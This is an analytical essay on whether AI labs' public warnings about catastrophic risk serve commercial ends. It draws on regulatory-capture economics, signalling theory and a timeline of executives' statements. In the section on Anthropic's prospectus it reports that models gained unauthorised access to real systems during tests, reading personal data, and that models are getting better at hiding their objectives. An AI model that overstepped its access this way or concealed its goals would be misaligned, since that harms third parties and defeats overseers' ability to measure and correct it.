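To take some invented numbers, suppose a company will be worth $1 trillion if its AI turns out to be extremely powerful and $100 billion if it doesn't. If investors give the first outcome a 20% chance, they should pay about $280 billion for the company. If a warning persuades them that the chance is 30%, they should pay $370 billion. But the warning may also prompt a government to ban the product, which would make the shares worthless. The company still gains on average if the warning creates less than about a 24% chance of a ban. Extinction may matter less to the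 share price than a ban, because investors would lose their money whichever company they had chosen.

A warning can also make a company look honest. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he had said so little about AI's benefits partly because companies that talk them up "can come off like propagandists". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes this passage and complains that he then talked up the benefits at length anyway. His reason for restraint would also be sound marketing advice. Marcus suspects a similar motive behind the calls for a slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), he said they looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the public backlash. If he is right, the public was already hostile and the labs hoped to calm people by agreeing with them.

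Labs also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom are frightened of AI. A company that shares their fear can offer them, besides pay, the chance to make the technology safer from the inside. This appeal probably works, but the fear is hard to fake for long, because recruits see what the company does every day and can quit publicly, as Coxon did.

### Fear, uncertainty and doubt

The computer industry has used fear to sell products before. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, an engineer who had left IBM and was selling competing machines, complained of the "fear, uncertainty and doubt" that IBM's salespeople spread among his potential customers. People shortened the phrase to FUD. The tactic helps the larger company because a nervous buyer tends to stay with the supplier they know.

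*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) describes a later case, in which the owners of DR-DOS, an operating system that competed with Microsoft's, accused Microsoft in 1996 of spreading FUD about DR-DOS and of announcing products that didn't yet exist so that customers would wait. In internal memos, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives had admitted that DR-DOS was better. Microsoft eventually settled for an estimated $275 million.

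Kherroubi Garcia, who founded a network for responsible AI, thinks AI companies now use the tactic on their own products, calling the technology dangerous to present themselves as the only people fit to look after it. But IBM wanted customers to fear Amdahl's computers, not its own. For the new version to work, people must fear competitors' AI more than the speaker's. A warning that careless companies will cause a disaster might achieve this, but a warning that nobody, including the company giving it, knows how to make the technology safe seems unlikely to. The evidence is also weaker than in the Microsoft case, because Kherroubi Garcia quotes only the AI companies' public statements.

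His editors add that the tactic "helps keep regulators at bay". David Sacks and Yann LeCun say almost the reverse, that Anthropic wants regulation because it would sideline competitors. Both claims could be true only if the company wants light rules for itself and heavy ones for others, a possibility economists have studied for more than fifty years.

### Rules that cost rivals more

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can forbid and compel, which no company can do alone. An industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would enter to claim a share, so it does better to ask for rules that keep them out. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

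Industries can also use rules to restrict substitutes for what they sell. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, he "overclaims" in his most famous line. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He also thought politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. When the government handed out quotas for imported oil, the smallest refiners got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest 3.8%. So a lab that invites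 regulation takes a risk, because its small rivals and its critics will help write the rules.

Regulation can benefit even a company that has to obey it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a dominant firm to hurt its competitors. It can cut its prices below cost, but then it loses money faster than they do. Or it can raise their costs, perhaps through a compulsory product standard that it already meets. It can then raise its own price at once, even if they stay in business.

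In their model, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a compulsory safety test adds $10 per unit to small labs' costs and $2 to a large lab's. If the small labs then sell less and the market price rises by $6, the large lab gains $4 per unit. But if customers would rather go without than pay more, or can switch to a free model from a country where the rule doesn't apply, the price hardly moves and the large lab loses about $2 per unit.

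In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then the executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. He recalls that as a government economist in the 1970s he expected industry to oppose expensive regulations, but some of its representatives were afraid he would get rid of them. This led him to the comparison between Baptists and bootleggers that Marc Andreessen later borrowed. Yandle's own example was the laws that closed bars on Sundays.

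Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that a lasting rule needs both groups, and that bootleggers care mostly about the details. They want less competition, so they would support a ban on Sunday sales but not one on Sunday drinking. In one of his examples, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl. Similar restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81% from a year earlier. The company also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own.

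Weyerhaeuser's profits didn't make the owl any less endangered. The company also didn't need an agreement with the environmentalists, which is why Yandle's theory suits the shared-incentive version of the charge better than the coordination version. The theory also suggests that an AI lab that only wants profit should support licences and tests it can easily pass, and oppose a pause that would stop its own sales. It fits AI less well in one respect, because Yandle's original bootleggers keep quiet and let the Baptists preach, whereas the heads of AI companies give the warnings themselves. They would have to be what he called, in the later article, bootleggers "in Baptist costumes".

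A rule that hurts small firms may still be a good rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug regulation. Large companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, but few people would want to abolish the tests. A sincere lab would also want its rivals to face the same rules, because its own caution achieves little if they ignore the danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) offers this as the charitable reading of the labs' calls for a slowdown. We can therefore learn more from the details of the law than from the request for regulation, which is weak evidence by itself.

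### What a warning costs

A company that has publicly warned that its product could cause a catastrophe will find it hard to argue in court later that nobody could have foreseen one. The warning may protect it from shareholders, though, who have less reason to sue over a risk the company disclosed. Swoboda and colleagues observe that talk of extinction also strengthens the case for regulating AI companies now, which is a problem for critics who think such talk is meant to avoid regulation. Some customers will take the warning seriously and buy nothing, and members of the public may come to hate the company.

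Most large companies seem to think it's safer not to mention AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to these risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any. Those that do "gain little credit for it, and may even invite criticism". These are mainly companies that use AI, and the risks are mostly more ordinary than extinction, so the finding may not fully apply to frontier labs. But it suggests that admitting to danger isn't generally a reliable way to impress people.

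Newport's comparison with a flammable Ford pickup shows how a warning can hurt sales, since nobody would buy the truck. But it leaves out that an AI able to take over the world would have to be very capable, which matters to investors, whereas flammability only makes a truck worse. A warning can only work as a boast when the danger comes from the same quality that people are paying for. A closer comparison might be a carmaker warning that its new model is dangerously fast, which would put off some drivers and attract others.

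Newport calls the labs' warnings "doom trolling" and thinks they are indefensible whether or not the companies are sincere. If they believe what they say, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The second point seems right, but the first is too hasty. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model of companies racing towards AGI. Once the market is large enough, the companies in the model keep racing even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. This doesn't excuse the labs, but it shows that a company can keep building something it doesn't think is safe.

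A commenter on Newport's post pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their product posed grave risks, but hid what they knew and kept selling it. One would normally expect the same of any company that believes its product is dangerous and cares mainly about money, so the labs' openness is harder to explain as ordinary greed.

Economists have modelled parts of this problem, but not yet the part that critics care about most, which is how a developer's warnings affect investors and customers. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, analyses how liability and the timing of a release should fit together, but does not consider what the developer says in public. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* is more relevant. It describes two competing labs, each with private evidence about danger, that must decide whether to fund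 a safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Each suspects the other of exaggerating to slow it down, so even a compelling warning may fail to make them act together. Sharing only the most alarming evidence makes the suspicion worse. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check them. However, the audience in that model is another lab with its own evidence, and investors and customers have much less information for judging a warning.

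### If fear sold, would every lab use it?

Some defenders of the labs reject the theory that doom warnings are marketing. They argue that if fear sold AI, every company that sells AI would be using it by now, much as phone makers all copied the touchscreen. Meta and Microsoft haven't, so the defenders conclude that fear can't be much of a sales tactic.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doom warnings are free advertising for the whole industry. But it assumes a warning would benefit every company equally, which is unlikely. Microsoft has a huge business to protect from regulators and angry customers, and doesn't need investors to believe in AGI to pay its bills. Meta has given many of its models away, so if it announced that AI might kill everyone, people would ask why it had released them.

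One company might therefore profit from fear because its rivals can't use it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the cost when it goes wrong, so they will pay its developer more for a safer one. A lab with a reputation for caution could profit from this, and more so if no other lab has that reputation. However, these customers are paying for safety, not for talk about extinction, so a lab would have to convince them that its warnings are a sign of a safer product.

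The advantage may not last, either. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that companies that reduce their risks can win more capital and contracts, and that competitors will notice and follow. If a safety brand consisted only of warnings, competitors could easily copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic called for a global slowdown within a fortnight of each other, which can't have done much to set either apart. A lasting brand needs actions that cost the company revenue, such as delaying a product for tests or turning down contracts.

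The safety-brand reply is plausible, but it makes the marketing theory harder to test. Critics could say that fear sells if every lab warned, and they can still say it sells for one lab if only that lab does. The theory isn't worth much unless it makes predictions that could turn out false. For example, it could predict that a lab will tone down its warnings once rivals copy them or customers start leaving because of them.

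### How far a warning should change your mind

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an act reveals something that words can't. In Spence's example, an employer can't tell which applicants are worth 1 to the company and which are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units, and 1 to everyone else. A stronger applicant who studies ends up with 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A weaker applicant who studied would end up with only 0.5, so they don't study. The employer can now tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing. But if studying cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

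A sceptic can say that AI might kill us all as easily as a believer can, so the statement alone doesn't show whether the speaker believes it. A warning that clearly loses the speaker money is some evidence of belief, because a believer is more willing to accept the loss.

Spence was writing about people who look for a job too rarely to build much of a reputation. The heads of AI companies speak often, so in principle the public could learn whom to trust. That works for forecasts about next year's models, but nobody can build a record of being right about extinction.

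Outsiders also find it hard to judge what an act costs a company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that businesses may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how states could reassure one another in an AI race, separates several kinds of costly signal. One is a sunk cost, like money a lab has already spent on safety research. Another is "tying hands", which means arranging to face a penalty later for breaking a promise. A lab could do this by signing a contract that fines it for releasing a model that fails a test, but not by making a voluntary promise that it can rewrite.

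An example with invented numbers shows why acts can matter so much more than words. It compares two explanations for a chief executive's warning. Under "sells", the executive warns only because it is good for business. Under "believes", the executive warns only because they think the warning is true. You start with even odds, 1 to 1, then multiply them by how much likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

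Suppose you start with even odds on whether a chief executive believes their warning or is using it to sell the product. If they would give the warning with 80% probability in either case, the odds stay at 1 to 1, however often they repeat it. Now suppose they do something expensive, which they would do with 50% probability if they believed the warning but only 10% if they were using it to sell. The act is five times as likely if they believe the warning, so the odds move to 5 to 1 in favor of belief, a probability of about 83%.

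This calculation assumes that the two explanations can't both be true, but often they can. We can add a third explanation, "both", and start with a one-in-three chance for each. If someone with both motives is as likely to make the sacrifice as a pure believer, then after it "believes" and "both" each have a probability of about 45%, and "sells" has about 9%. The sacrifice is strong evidence that the chief executive believes the warning, raising the probability from 67% to 91%. It is only weak evidence against a sales motive, whose probability falls from 67% to 55%.

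Even three explanations are too simple, because they treat a motive as something a person either has or lacks. Someone who both fears AI and wants sales might give up a month's sales but not the company, so the size of the sacrifice matters too. The motives can also depend on each other. A chief executive who thinks the most careful company must win the race will want sales because they fear AI, and there may then be no answer to which motive made them speak.

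## What AI executives have said in public, in private and to investors

The heads of the leading AI labs don't sound more or less alarmed in any regular pattern that follows their fundraising, but some have changed their tone a great deal, and a few of the changes look convenient. If fear sells AI, they should sound most frightened when they need money and calmer once fear starts to hurt them. They have been talking in public for more than a decade, so anyone can compare their statements with what their companies were doing at the time.

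### From 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster, but that it probably wouldn't kill everyone, whereas AI could. He had no AI company to advertise then, but by June he was helping to found OpenAI. That month he said that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected both remarks around the end of 2024, along with many others by technology executives.

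Elon Musk's record is harder to interpret. In 2014 he said "We are summoning the demon," according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked labs for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. About two weeks before the letter appeared, he had incorporated his own AI company, which he announced as xAI that July. The company had no model to pause, so a halt would have held back OpenAI and Google while Musk hired researchers and bought chips. But the company can't explain why he was giving much the same warning nine years before he founded it.

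In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Earlier that month Altman had testified under oath to US senators. Lovely points out that when asked there about the worst case, Altman didn't mention extinction, though in January he had answered a similar question with "Lights out for all of us". By November he was saying that he didn't expect extinction and thought "it's going to be great". In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he named only one risk, job disruption, and played it down.

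Amodei also softened his warnings. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. This much-quoted estimate covered more than extinction. It included misuse by governments, conflict between them and societies that can't cope. A year later he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, 14,000 words on how good life with AI could be, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. When an interviewer asked for his latest estimate in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term p(doom), that society should measure risks as they come up, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

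Warnings about jobs and hacking then became more prominent. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, argues that the executives had merely replaced one frightening sales pitch with another, because talk of extinction had become "passé". Her charge is stronger for jobs than for extinction, because an employer may want software that can do its staff's work, while no customer wants a product that could cause extinction. There was soon evidence for the warnings about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in decades-old software.

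Amodei was warning of catastrophe again by then. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words. He wrote that humanity "needs to wake up" and that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it had been three years before, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). He presents this essay and his cheerful one of 2024 as parts of the same story. The first described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and the second is about getting there, so he wouldn't accept that he had alternated. That is a fair reading of the essays, but it doesn't account for his remark about slowing down.

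After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in April, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found this unconvincing from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI. Altman also accused Anthropic that year of "fear-based marketing". His new tone may have suited OpenAI as it prepared to sell shares, but he may also have wanted calm because his home had been attacked.

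In June *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), from the marketing trade site The State of AI, repeated the writer Cal Newport's claim that some investors were asking founders, off the record, to stop terrifying their customers. The site predicted that AI companies would replace "existential" with "enterprise-grade" before the share sales. This was one of the few testable versions of the marketing theory, and it proved wrong for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), the company had already suggested a slowdown that month, days after filing to go public, though only if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. In October it used the word "existential" in its prospectus.

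Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for a global slowdown and independent auditors. He wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough, and that "we must slow the pace". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly posted their agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

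That day fits the claim of coordination better than any other since 2015, because four rivals posted the same message within hours. But they were responding in public to an essay that anyone could read. Even companies that sincerely wanted to slow down would need to do it together, because each fears that the others will carry on. The posts are weak evidence of sincerity too, since they don't oblige anyone to slow down.

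The table sets the main statements beside the nearest large deal or product launch.

| Date | Statement | Tone | Company business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity | Alarm | OpenAI doesn't exist until December |
| June 2015 | Altman expects the end of the world, and great companies first | Both | He is helping to found OpenAI |
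| January 2023 | Altman says the worst case is "lights out" | Alarm | ChatGPT is two months old; Microsoft agrees to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI |
| March 2023 | Musk signs the pause letter | Alarm | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Musk incorporates his own AI company |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the extinction statement | Alarm | Anthropic raised $450 million a week earlier |
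| October 2023 | Amodei gives his 10% to 25% estimate | Alarm | Amazon has just agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic |
| November 2023 | Altman says the future will be "great" | Promotion | OpenAI staff are preparing to sell shares |
| September 2024 | Altman publishes *The Intelligence Age* | Promotion | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion nine days later |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace* | Promotion | Amazon invests another $4 billion in Anthropic in November |
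| December 2024 | Altman says human-level AI will "matter much less" than people think | Reassurance | OpenAI previews its o3 model |
| May 2025 | Amodei warns about office jobs | Job warning | Anthropic released Claude 4 days earlier |
| July 2025 | Altman compares building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project | Both | OpenAI releases GPT-5 in August |
| January 2026 | Amodei says humanity must wake up | Alarm | Anthropic raises $30 billion in February |
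| April 2026 | Altman calls fear justified and asks for calmer language | Both | Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March; Anthropic announces Mythos |
| June 2026 | Anthropic suggests a slowdown, if its global peers agree | Alarm | Anthropic filed confidentially to go public days earlier |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree | Alarm | Anthropic is preparing its share sale; Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, filed its prospectus in May |
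| October 2026 | Anthropic tells investors about existential risk | Both | It publishes its prospectus |
| November 2026 | Altman and Amodei both oppose letting AI govern society | Reassurance | Anthropic's shares have been trading for a week |

### What the dates can show

The last column could seem to support almost any theory, because deals and launches are so frequent. If a lab had a total of ten funding rounds, share sales and major launches in a year, scattered at random, about 83% of all days would fall within 30 days of at least one of them. A deal close to a warning is therefore very weak evidence that the two are linked. A critic would need to show that alarmed statements come close to fundraising more often than cheerful ones do.

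The table gives them little support. Altman and Amodei published their most optimistic essays shortly before large investments in 2024, and Amodei published his most pessimistic one shortly before a larger investment in 2026. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion by the following June, according to Fortune (2026), while Amodei, its chief executive, was telling humanity to wake up. Investors evidently put in money after either kind of essay. They probably cared more about the company's sales, which were growing very fast, than about Amodei's essays.

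A need to raise venture capital can't explain why Hassabis signed the 2023 statement and backed the slowdown in 2026, because Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. Google does have shareholders, though, and it might gain from rules that burden smaller labs.

When Musk warned about AI in 2014 and Altman did in February 2015, neither ran an AI lab, so they weren't advertising their own. But dates can't explain why someone changed their mind. Lovely thinks Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI got closer to profit and he got closer to power. That is plausible, and it fits the prediction that companies will drop the alarm once it starts to hurt them. Altman may also have found ChatGPT less frightening than he had expected. Amodei fits the prediction badly, because he grew more alarmed in 2026 just as public hostility to AI was making such warnings riskier for his company.

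### The chiefs who dismiss the danger

Lovely's collection grew out of an essay on whether Big Tech had invented the extinction story. He gathered published interviews, blog posts and passages from books, and asked readers to send him anything he had missed. He focused on the leaders of the largest technology companies because he thought the press had neglected their views.

Most of these executives were relaxed about the risk from AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". In 2024 he said nothing the industry would build in the next year came close to posing such a risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that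 most labs depend on, told a reporter in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and that it was "no different than how microwaves work".

A few executives were less consistent. Nadella had told CBS a few months earlier that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Huang told an audience that no AI should learn "without a human in the loop". Sundar Pichai of Google said the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it, but the broadcast then turned to fake images and disinformation. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, used "existential risk" to mean many people dying, mainly through deliberate misuse, and also wanted America to win the race to build AGI.

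Lovely's evidence counts against the idea that the whole industry promotes doom, though Microsoft and Meta have their own reasons to keep quiet. Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on one such reason. Zuckerberg once invited Musk to dinner with several Facebook researchers to persuade him that the danger was exaggerated. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Critics who suspect a commercial motive behind the warnings have the same reason to suspect people who dismiss the danger.

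Lovely's survey isn't a systematic sample. He made it while arguing for one side, and he didn't count statements or set rules for which to include. Some of the dismissals date from 2016 and 2018, when the best AI was much weaker, so they are weak evidence of what the same people think now. The survey also omits the investors and most of what the labs' own leaders had said, which Lovely says he left for later.

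Jascha Bareis, a social scientist at the University of Fribourg, came to a very different conclusion about a similar group of people. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) covers chatbot companies' websites, New York Times articles and the statements of 17 prominent technology figures between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis treats warnings of apocalypse and promises of salvation as parts of the same hype, and he argues that people who drive hype aren't exactly lying, because they don't care whether what they say is true.

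His method makes the group look more united than it is. He found his 17 people by following their references to one another, which was likely to produce a connected network. The list includes Huang and Marc Andreessen, who dismiss the danger, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who warn about it and don't sell chatbots. It leaves out Amodei and Hassabis. A study of public statements also can't establish that the speakers don't care about the truth, because that is a claim about their state of mind.

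Parts of Lovely's account were out of date by late 2026. He had noticed that even Amodei and Altman were becoming more cheerful, but both have since called for a slowdown. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Meta has also moved away from calling fears about AI hysterical. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, now cites a coming "superintelligence moment" as a reason for people to keep control.

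### Private words

A lab leader who thought the danger was imaginary would presumably say so to colleagues. Lawsuits, leaks and reporting have made some of lab leaders' private conversations public.

Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the case made some of the founders' emails public. In one from 2015, Altman told Musk that their planned lab would "aggressively support all regulation". In the same email he argued that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned Musk and Altman that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him use AGI to become a dictator.

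The founders sound worried in these emails, which they wrote to one another years before ChatGPT. Much of their worry is about who would control AI, and nobody in the emails suggests using fear to attract customers. The emails are a biased sample, though, because a lawsuit about OpenAI's founding mission was likely to turn up messages about it.

In May 2023, the month Altman asked Congress to regulate AI, a software company called Humanloop published a summary of a private conversation with him. According to the summary, he wanted rules for future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate or ban existing ones. Humanloop took the summary down at OpenAI's request. The two positions are compatible, and he later said much the same in public, but they would also suit a company that was selling its existing models and had only planned the dangerous ones.

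Other private remarks suggest real belief in the danger. Musk told Zuckerberg at their dinner "I genuinely believe this is dangerous", although Metz writes that the other guests couldn't tell whether he was posturing. DeepMind's founders refused to sell their company without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee any AGI they built. When a journalist asked an employee of one leading lab whether the founders took extinction seriously, the employee reported discussing it with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thinks AI might replace humanity and doesn't much mind, a more alarming view than Google has ever advertised. He has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist".

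People in the industry who discuss fear as a message mostly treat it as bad for business. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was built on "fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite. "Our positive message will win over time," she wrote. Her account of a competitor may be unfair, but the memo shows that at least one lab thought it could win customers by sounding more positive. The memo is also hard to reconcile with an agreement between the two companies on messaging. The investors Newport described also wanted less fearful messaging.

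Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, cites a report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately "gaming out scenarios for a public and political revolt" after a disaster. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and they want to influence the laws that politicians would pursue afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises cover many scenarios and that it regards none as inevitable. This sounds like real fear combined with political calculation, but the fear is of a cyberattack and its consequences for the industry, which would be far less severe than human extinction.

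The executives may not be able to impose a single message. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes senior researchers who repeatedly clash with their companies' strategy in public. The labs need these researchers too much to ignore them, and any deal on AI, with other labs or with the government, would also have to satisfy them.

### What Anthropic told investors

Unlike an essay, a prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits from investors if it misstates or leaves out an important fact. Journalists wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would describe the risk of human extinction in its prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting the passage. The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would describe extinction in ordinary business language about regulation, reputation and liability.

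The prediction was about half right. The filing does mention existential risk, but in a very carefully worded sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes the concerns to people inside the company as well as to researchers, regulators and others. They worry that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The sentence doesn't tell investors that the company shares this worry, and it gives no probability, whereas Amodei has estimated 10% to 25%.

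Boilerplate explains some of this. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* notes that companies list risks because the law requires it and because the list protects them from later lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits also gives them a reason to list too many risks, since shareholders are unlikely to sue over a danger that never arrived. So the prospectus is better evidence that Anthropic isn't hiding dangers than that it isn't exaggerating them.

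The company may also have had little choice about mentioning existential risk in its prospectus. Its chief executive and several of its researchers had publicly warned of catastrophe, and leaving this out would have looked misleading. If the company included the sentence because of those earlier warnings, it shouldn't count as separate evidence that the warnings were sincere.

The length of Anthropic's risk section is also less remarkable than it looks. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But Meta went public in 2012, and the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology doesn't threaten human survival, has since run to 50,400 words. SpaceX is a closer comparison, since it now owns xAI and its founder has been warning about AI for longer than Amodei. Its risk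 factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, while Anthropic's filled 93 of 335, or about 28%, by Ortutay's page counts.

Anthropic's filing contains details that boilerplate doesn't explain. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also warns, Nolan reports, that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so it may become worse at measuring whether they are safe. The company says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. The incidents are the most valuable part of the filing, because Anthropic could get into serious trouble for inventing them. They show that its models sometimes do things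 they shouldn't, but not that AI might kill everyone.

The filing is also promotional. In it, Anthropic says AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did, and may bring cures for major diseases within reach. Ortutay thinks the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. Yet Anthropic told investors in the draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If caution reliably brought in customers, a company trying to sell shares would have had good reason to say so.

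Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The law requires companies to disclose only risks to shareholders, so Anthropic did what it had to. But this focus can make the filing read strangely, because it describes AI systems acting on their own and at scale as something that could adversely affect the business.

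### The quarrel of November 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November. Less than a week later, its rivals were arguing with it about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited an old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people at Anthropic talk about AI as grandly among themselves as they do in public.

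Amodei had said things his critics could use against him. In February he had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also argued that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But he had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Without naming Anthropic, Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to keep "agency over the future". These remarks come close to doom warnings, since a permanent loss of control would count as doom. But they are aimed at somebody else's plans, so they are more like the fear IBM's salespeople once spread about Amdahl's computers than the labs' usual warnings about their own products. The executives also had a defensive reason. Mills reports that some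 AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed the backlash against the whole industry.

Amodei answered on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug would often save lives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. The news site that published the original report stood by it. His distinction is reasonable, but some decisions, such as who gets treated first in a hospital, would be hard to put on either side of it.

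Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In his view, they repeat slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also found that the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, because Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and Amodei says he opposes one too. Amodei was now accusing his rivals of using reassurance to sell, after Altman had accused Anthropic of using fear. Both may be right, but their accusations are hard to reconcile with a coordinated campaign.

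## Who else holds the fear, and what they gave up to voice it

Amodei, Altman and Musk each run a company that might profit from fear of AI, so their statements alone can't show whether the fear depends on having something to sell. But many people without an AI company have expressed the same fear, some of them before computers could play chess well.

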